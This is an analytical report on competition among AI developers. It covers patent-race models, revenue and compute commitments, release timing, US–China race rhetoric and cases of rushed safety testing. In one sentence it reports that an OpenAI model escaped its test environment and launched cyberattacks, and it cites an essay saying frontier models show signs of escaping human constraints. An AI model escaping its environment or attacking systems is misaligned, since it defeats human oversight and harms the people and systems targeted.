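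Now suppose there are only two firms and one has a head start, so that each dollar it spends does as much as *a* dollars spent by its rival. Both firms then spend 100*a*/(1 + *a*)² million on research:

| Leader's advantage (*a*) | Research spending by each firm | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | $25.0 million | 50% | $20.0 million |
| 3 | $18.8 million | 25% | $1.3 million |
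| 9 | $9.0 million | 10% | −$4.0 million |

Firms spend most when they are level. When one firm leads by 9, the other is better off closing its laboratory, and the leader can then take its time. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where firms advance step by step and both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

The race-to-the-precipice model seems to contradict this, because there the weakest teams take the most risk. The results differ because a firm saves money by leaving a patent race, whereas a weak team that cuts safety loses almost nothing unless it wins. A trailing AI company could be in either position, depending on how much of its spending it can still avoid. If the laggard in the example had already signed a contract for its $5 million laboratory, quitting would save it nothing, and it would stay in for the 10% chance.

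### Changes of leader

No patent protects the developer of the best AI model, and it doesn't lead for long. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a 23-day period. Google was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index at the end of that year. By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the model score used in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies. The best model also depends on the task, so two companies can lead at the same time.

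The lead in revenue has changed hands too. Rijo gives Anthropic's figures from its filing. OpenAI's come from an unnamed person quoted in 金融界's *季度首破100亿美元，同比增近两倍* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report, and the two earlier OpenAI figures here follow from the growth rates in it:

| Quarterly revenue | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
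| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | About $7 billion | Just over $10 billion |

OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and in the summer of 2025 it earned about two and a half times as much as Anthropic. A year later it earned much less than Anthropic. The companies count revenue differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Estimates of OpenAI's current sales also conflict. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put them at a rate of $50 billion a year, while Parekh was still using about $70 billion in late November. The lower figure fits better with a quarter in which OpenAI earned just over $10 billion.

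Anthropic was third of the three on Epoch AI's index just before its revenue took off, so general capability is a poor guide to who will earn most. Model quality still matters, though. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the drop to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, so Anthropic stopped growing faster than OpenAI but lost very little ground to it. OpenAI's revival was also brief. Its annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion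 Through November* (2026).

### Prices, switching and open models

The price of any given level of AI capability falls very quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. In November 2022 a million tokens (chunks of text) from such a model cost $20. By October 2024 they cost 7 cents, a fall of about 19-fold a year, or 22% a month. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the rate varied by task, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

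At the frontier, developers have kept much more control over prices. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and would have grown by $6.0 billion without price cuts on new models and contract discounts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Customers evidently pay a good price for the newest capability and very little for last year's, which gives developers a reason to sell each capability while it is new.

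Business customers can leave easily, at least under the terms of their contracts. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it earned in that quarter. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

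Few business customers seemed to leave their AI supplier in 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed business users in mid-2025 and found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A company that buys from several developers can also shift work between them without leaving any.

Anthropic's own measure of loyalty doesn't show how many customers stayed. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. The figure would be the same whether all of them had stayed or half had left and the other half were spending eighteen times as much.

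Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, but in Menlo's survey they handled just 13% of businesses' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. Those figures predate cheap, strong models such as Kimi K3, so the share may well have risen. Open models also hold down prices without taking many customers, because once a free model can do a job, no developer can charge much more for that job than the cost of running the free model.

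### A market shared by a few

These figures don't fit a winner-take-all market. The company with the longest head start lost the lead in revenue, and both leaders are growing fast enough that second place is still worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

They don't describe a commodity market either, where competition pushes prices down to the cost of supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion it spent on the computing that served its customers, according to Kahn. It spent most of the difference, $9.7 billion, on computing for research and future models. The firms in the patent example spend nearly all of their prize on trying to win it, and something similar seems to be happening here.

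The market is best described as a few companies sharing the frontier, with something close to a commodity market several months behind them.

This could change if AI starts to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this speed-up. Rijo reports that Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The market could become much closer to winner-take-all if one company reached that point well before the others and kept its methods secret, though it might stay much as it is if several reached it together.

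### Bills that come due anyway

AI companies have also promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. In an amendment filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic can avoid some of this spending, since about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total a week earlier came with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But if Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and KSL reports similar terms with Amazon.

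Amodei explained at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, customers go to rivals, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. Even so, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

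Fixed bills are the same whether a model comes out in March or April, so they are a reason to prefer March only if the sales lost by waiting could leave the company unable to pay, or could make investors doubt that it will. They also keep a trailing company in the race, as with the laggard that has already signed for its laboratory.

### What a month's delay would cost

Anthropic's filings from November 2026 give enough figures to estimate the cost of releasing a new model a month late:

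| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Average monthly revenue, July–September 2026 | 5.7 |
| Average monthly commitments, October 2026–September 2027 | 5.9 |
| Average monthly commitments, October 2027–December 2030 | 9.8 |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | 146.6 |

A delay would reduce Anthropic's revenue growth, but the company would keep the $5.7 billion because customers would go on paying for the existing models. It owes the $5.9 billion with or without a delay. Revenue grew by about 13.6% a month in the third quarter. If growth stopped for one month and then resumed at the same rate, revenue over a three-month period would be about $2.6 billion, or 12%, lower. That $2.6 billion is less than 2% of the cash and credit Anthropic had available.

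The loss would continue for as long as growth did, since the company would always be a month behind where it would have been. Over a year at the same growth rate, the loss would total about $20 billion. Anthropic expects growth to slow, which would make the loss smaller. The estimate is also pessimistic because it assumes all growth depends on the delayed model, when customers were still finding new uses for the old ones.

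It leaves out customers who go to a rival during the delay. If they took a tenth of Anthropic's usage-based revenue with them, the company would lose about $450 million a month until it won that revenue back. It also leaves out the stock market. Parekh put Anthropic's value at about $1.2 trillion, so if a delay led investors to value the company even 1% lower, its shareholders would lose $12 billion.

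A month's delay therefore looks expensive but easily survivable. A year without growth would be more serious. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion over the year and owe $71 billion for computing alone, and the monthly computing bill would then rise to about 1.7 times monthly revenue. These commitments put much more pressure on a company to keep growing than to release any particular model this month.

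### Why a small lead can still cause haste

Even a small advantage from being first can bring a release forward. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets the rest. A firm with no rival waits until further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in getting paid. When there are two firms, each is tempted to release just before the other, so they keep moving their release dates earlier until going first is worth no more than coming second with a better product.

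In the paper's example, quality after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*), where 1 is a perfect model that does no harm. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the first release comes at these times:

| Split between first and second | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 51/49 | 1.7 years | 81% |
| 55/45 | 1.05 years | 65% |
| 60/40 | 0.7 years | 51% |
| 90/10 | 1 month | 8% |

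An advantage of only two percentage points brings the release forward by almost nine months. The first departure from an even split does the most damage, so making an AI market less winner-take-all may do little for safety unless it removes nearly all the advantage.

The model exaggerates the value of being first, though, because market shares depend only on which firm releases first. A much better product that arrives later never wins over the first firm's customers. Anthropic's growth since 2025 suggests that real customers are less loyal. Qi also has both firms release at the early date, but on the paper's own figures a firm would do better to let its rival go first and follow at 2.4 years with a finished product. Then only one firm has to rush, although one dangerous release may be enough to cause harm.

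Qi finds that a compulsory waiting period makes matters worse if the developer can't improve the model while it waits. With a 55/45 split and a six-month wait, the first firm would submit its model six months earlier, at 42% quality instead of 65%. A required quality standard avoids this, because a developer gains nothing by submitting early if the model fails. A waiting period does less harm if the developer can use it to find and fix faults.

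When a lead will be short, each day of it can matter more. Suppose a rival will match a developer's new model on June 1, regardless of when the developer releases it. Releasing on March 1 would give the developer the best product for three months, but waiting until April 1 to finish safety tests would shorten its lead by a third. The same delay would take less than 1% of a ten-year lead, unless a rival was close enough to release first during that month.

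## Beliefs about falling behind

A developer that needs one more month of safety tests has to guess whether a rival will release during that month and how much being first is worth. A mistake in either guess can make a careful developer hurry.

Suppose a developer can skip its last three months of tests. Doing so would add five percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs it $400 million, an average cost of $20 million. Being first is worth an extra $100 million, but skipping the tests secures this only if a rival would otherwise have deployed first during those three months. If the chance of that is really 10%, skipping the tests gains the developer only $10 million on average, so it should finish them. But if it believes the chance is 50%, it expects to gain $50 million and skips them.

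Overestimating the prize has the same effect, and the two errors multiply. If the developer overestimates either the chance or the prize by half, it values haste at $15 million and still finishes its tests. If it overestimates both by half, it values haste at $22.5 million and skips them.

Acting on a mistaken belief can also make it true. Suppose two developers intend to finish their tests, and the first hears a false rumour that the second is about to release. The first hurries, the second sees this and hurries too, and the first concludes that the rumour was right. An outsider who sees only the two rushed releases can't tell whether both developers wanted to race. The second developer's behaviour before anyone reacted to the rumour is better evidence.

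Fear of falling behind can speed a developer up, but a developer that thinks it has no chance of winning may give up, like the laggard in a patent race.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is the fullest record of private reasoning. It collects emails that Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made public and others that OpenAI published itself. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December.

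Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, to offer recruits more money.

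In the example above, Musk's rule is right from the developer's own point of view. If the developer hurries when the chance of losing first place is really 10%, it loses $10 million on average. If it waits when the chance is really 50%, it gives up $30 million. But if the accident would also cost other people $1.6 billion, hurrying costs them $80 million on average, while much of what the developer gains comes from its rival. Overestimating a competitor therefore does less harm when the developer responds by raising salaries than when it responds by skipping tests.

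By January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and demanded immediate and dramatic action. His evidence included a chart of papers submitted to one conference, where Google had 83 and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to expand, but wrote the same day that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left OpenAI's board the next month, though he had also failed to get control of the organisation.

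The emails show that fear of a rival drove decisions about pay, fundraising and computing power, but none of those from 2015 to early 2018 proposes cutting safety work. The emails are also a selection, and each side in a lawsuit has reason to publish what helps it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, for example, accuses Musk's lawyers of quoting Brockman's private journal out of context.

China comes up as a rival in only one exchange from this period. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a path from non-profit to for-profit company and then to government project. A week earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk doubted the non-profit structure. The founders were designing a for-profit one before the article appeared, so the news about China gave them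 an extra reason for a change they already wanted.

OpenAI's founding may have helped create the race its founders feared. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to start Anthropic, so two attempts to make the field safer each added a competitor. Google sped up its work after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Google's DeepMind was openly pursuing AGI before OpenAI existed, and Google might have raced even without OpenAI.

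### Staff, investors and governments

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a memo to staff working on the company's Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He recommended working about 60 hours a week and complained that Google's products were overrun with filters. That complaint links competition to looser restrictions more directly than anything in the OpenAI emails. Still, some filters only block harmless questions, and removing those doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. The memo was internal until it leaked, but Brin was trying to motivate people, so it isn't a plain record of his reasoning.

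Other company heads have argued that spending too little is worse than spending too much. Sundar Pichai of Google told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow. Both were defending spending that worried shareholders. Pichai argued partly that Google could find other uses for surplus data centres. That reasoning doesn't extend to skipping safety tests, because a company that releases an unsafe model has no similar fallback.

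Anthropic calls its decision to build frontier models a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This resembles Altman's 2015 argument, and it depends on believing that rivals would probably succeed without Anthropic and would be less careful.

AI companies usually name China as the rival when they address governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument over almost a decade. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and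 used it to support every policy it wanted, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that year that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world".

Anthropic also stresses competition with China, mainly to argue for restrictions on chip exports. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

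| Speaker | Audience | Rival | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Musk | Google | A new laboratory |
| Musk, 2016 | OpenAI's founders | DeepMind | Higher pay for recruits |
| Altman, 2017 | Intelligence officials | China | Billions in public funding |
| Brin, 2025 | Google staff | Other AI developers | Longer hours, fewer filters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | White House | China | Data centres, looser copyright rules |
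| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Senate and public | China | Tighter chip controls |

The founders wrote to one another about their fear of other companies, but they or their companies warned of China when they wanted something from a government. A few documents can't prove that the public warnings were insincere. China's laboratories were much weaker in 2016 than they are now, so the founders could have sincerely changed their minds. Commercial interest also doesn't always lead companies to warn of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology.

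### "Whoever wins AI wins"

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, made a strong version of the race argument to Washington. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and that America needed a trillion-dollar programme of power stations and data centres. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion. Betting money on his forecast is some evidence that he believes it, but it also means he profits if governments and companies act on it.

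The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects that this assumes a single finish line, when the United States and China are not converging on the same path. Officials in Washington have also disagreed about what winning means. Key members of the Biden administration worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they restricted chip sales to keep China from reaching it. But Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, the race is for market share, and selling more chips abroad could help win it.

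In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and launched cyberattacks, Trump said he was considering controls but didn't want America to "come in second to China", which he said had "virtually no controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). In fact, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, although its rules have focused more on political content than on loss of control. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. He said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

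Trump has also said that America leads China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true, because the lead in chips is commanding but experts put the lead in models at a few months. Believing in a large lead gives a country less reason to rush than fearing second place does, since a country that is far ahead can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead.

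### The case against race language

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. The description can make countries less willing to consult and cooperate, and can start the race it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose other ways of talking about AI, for example as a shared effort to solve global problems. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) similarly argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind.

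Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, American politicians routinely spoke of a race with China. He argued that the story of both countries racing for a decisive strategic advantage was false but could become self-fulfilling. He also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent.

The article gives one example of how the prophecy might work. At a meeting in Shanghai just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is relevant evidence because it shows American language affecting a Chinese debate, but it is only one person's remark.

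Opponents of AI safety rules have also used race language. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the warning's effect is uncertain.

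Some people who fear China also support safety rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei warns that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy" and also calls for mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block dangerous models. In *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026), the Internet Governance Project finds it odd that so many people want both to slow AI down and to beat China. The two aims are compatible if chip controls delay China by at least as long as the testing takes, but otherwise a government has to choose between them.

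Whether the critics are right depends largely on China. A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and dismissing a real race as fiction would also be dangerous.

### Whether China is racing for the same thing

China's government wants to lead in AI, and its 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader by 2030. Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, repeats Xi Jinping's view that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for the country. Yu heads a state research institute and published the article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal.

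The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want AGI in particular. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive described AGI as the main goal.

China's state policy on AGI is less clear. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on getting AI into industry, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, as it probably would for an all-out attempt at AGI. Several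 leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI must learn by acting in the physical world.

Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But one start-up's total is a poor measure of a country's ambition, and Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips to buy. A laboratory that wants AGI but can't get the chips will work on efficiency and applications, and so will one that never wanted AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned their models to need much less computing power, which would be useful whether or not a company wants AGI. How Chinese companies act if chips become plentiful would be more informative.

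In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in the party journal Qiushi in November 2026, Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals that people did not intend, and might even threaten human survival. A party journal probably would not print this if Chinese officials considered the danger an American fantasy. The essay therefore weakens the claim that only the American side is worried. That claim matters because a race can start if even one side doubts the danger.

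The essay isn't an offer to stop, however. It blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs that have damaged trust between the major powers. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a digest of the essay's recommendations, calls for safety "red lines" and for keeping AI under human control, but recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also says innovation and risk control should advance together. A government could sincerely publish all of this and still develop AI as fast as it can, as the American companies that warn about extinction do.

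Some people in China also see America as reckless. An interviewer for People's Daily (2026) said that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor in pursuit of superintelligence. The scientist Zeng Yi replied that it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. Trump has made a similar accusation against China, saying it has virtually no controls. If each government believes the other is reckless, each has a reason to hurry, and its haste will seem to confirm the other's belief.

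The evidence suggests that China is more likely racing to use AI and keep up with the frontier than staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. It doesn't show that China would stay out of a race to superintelligence if it thought America was about to win.

### Two overestimated rivals

American work on the atomic bomb began partly from fear of a German one. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb, and Germany did have a uranium project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale attempt to build a bomb during the war, while the United States went on to spend about $2 billion. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because his reason for joining no longer applied.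 Almost all the others stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

Correcting a belief about a rival may come too late to stop the work that the belief started. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had its own momentum, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose.

In February 1960, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961, but it had only 4. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed "missile gap", which satellite photographs had largely disproved by September 1961. His administration still planned a much larger missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. American haste probably contributed to the Soviet build-up, but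 nobody can know how many missiles the Soviets would have built anyway.

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because the two technologies work and spread differently, and because a Cold War frame leaves out every country except the United States and China. The comparison fails particularly for beliefs about rivals, because American analysts in 1960 couldn't inspect a Soviet missile, whereas anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it. The greater uncertainty in AI is about a rival's unreleased work and its intentions, which satellites can't reveal. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Belief in a missile gap led America to build more missiles than it needed, but a country that rushes an AI may lose control of it.

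### When the rival really is close

Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government surprised in this way has little time to prepare defences or negotiate. A developer that underestimates a rival may likewise lose the customers and investors who pay for its safety research. If the rival is also less careful, the public is worse off too, which is the strongest part of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier.

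Chinese developers are close behind American ones by several measures. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed to two or three months, from an estimated 12 to 14. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on a test of reasoning about software flaws. Those examples favour China, and CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that the gap was about eight months. The size of the gap matters for safety because America could spend three months on extra tests and still be ahead if its lead were eight months, but not if it were two.

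A close rival should also lower a developer's estimate of what winning is worth. If China can match each American model within two months, being first gives about two months of advantage. Asia Society cites the narrow gap to argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that the winner won't take all. The usual argument for racing combines a rival who is close behind with a permanent advantage for the winner. Both can be true only if a short lead can become decisive before the rival catches up.

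China could also reach AGI without making it a national goal, by continuing to follow a few months behind. The claim that China isn't racing for AGI is therefore weak reassurance for anyone who fears a Chinese AGI. But if Chinese developers get most of their progress from American discoveries, as the follower at first does in Gan's model, an American slowdown would slow China too, at least until its developers ran out of American work to copy.

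## Whether AI developers have cut safety work to keep up

In their emails, OpenAI's founders expressed fear of Google but did not propose cutting safety tests. What developers have done since 2023 is closer to what the race models predict. They have hurried safety tests before some important launches, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published rules that allow them to weaken their own safeguards if a rival is careless. The evidence that pressure from a rival caused any particular cut is much weaker.

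In each case, the questions are whether the developer did less safety work than it otherwise would have and whether a rival was the reason. The evidence varies widely in quality. A company's own documents are more reliable about its rules than about its motives. Named testimony at least lets readers judge the speaker's position, while anonymous reporting requires them to trust the journalist's choice of sources. The weakest evidence is a motive inferred from the timing of events.

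| Date | Case | Evidence of hurried or weaker safety work | Evidence that rivals were the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Inference | Inference |
| March 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot | Anonymous reporting | Anonymous reporting |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Anonymous reporting, with a partial admission from OpenAI | Inference |
| April 2025 | Shorter testing at OpenAI | Anonymous reporting | Inference |
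| April 2025 | OpenAI's new safety framework | Company document | Company document |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's "code red" | None | Anonymous reporting of an earlier launch date |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's new safety policy | Company document | Company document |

### The chatbots of 2023

ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "code red" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft then added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Google released Bard about six weeks later.

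Two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Of the other employees who tested Bard shortly before the launch, one called it "a pathological liar" and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). That article relied on 18 people and screenshots of internal discussions, and it attributed the launch to a race to keep up. These accounts are good evidence that Google overrode warnings from its own staff. However, the danger was bad advice, and nobody suggested that Bard could cause a catastrophe.

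The case against Microsoft is weaker. Its chatbot gave bizarre and disturbing replies in long conversations. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) cites critics who thought that Microsoft, in its rush to be first, may not have tested such conversations enough. The critics inferred hurried testing from the replies, but careful testing can miss faults too. Microsoft's ethicists had also warned in writing that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. They did so about half a year before ChatGPT came out and ten months before the Google reviewers objected, so Microsoft already had the warnings when the chatbot race began. If competition did hurry Microsoft, the company was trying to get ahead of Google rather than catch up with it.

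### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The company had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and had since written a protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use that protocol.

Three anonymous people told the Washington Post that staff felt pressured to rush safety tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints.

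A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week and said the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week was enough to complete them. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that it had cut corners. The team had rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready. It had also agreed with the chief technology officer that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI had something to launch either way. But the plan also kept the launch date fixed, and the team had to warn OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have limited time to study the results.

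Two former employees criticized OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term safety, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, before the launch, so his account is evidence about OpenAI's general practice, not about GPT-4o itself.

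The single week also covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 people outside the company tested versions of the model from early March, about two months before the launch, until late June. Customers were therefore using GPT-4o for more than a month before this testing ended. Some of the later testing may have been for multimedia features that OpenAI had held back.

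The final safety report for GPT-4o came out after the model did. Similarly, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model card in April. When a report comes out late, outsiders can't check the tests until people are already using the model. The wait can be longer still with internal deployment, which began six weeks before Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A late report doesn't prove late testing, because a company can finish its tests before it writes them up.

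None of the people quoted about GPT-4o said that a rival had determined the launch date. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, so it plausibly wanted to upstage Google. That would explain why the date was fixed, and a fixed date would explain why testing was rushed, but both explanations are inferences.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this reckless. Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to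 innovate* (2025), but they added no independent evidence because they all relied on the same article.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline in safety work. GPT-4 was a large advance that OpenAI tested before it had a formal protocol, whereas many later releases were updates to models it had already examined. OpenAI had also automated some of its testing, so a few days of tests could replace weeks of manual work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, every covered model goes through automated tests, and experts carry out slower "deep dives" only when the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

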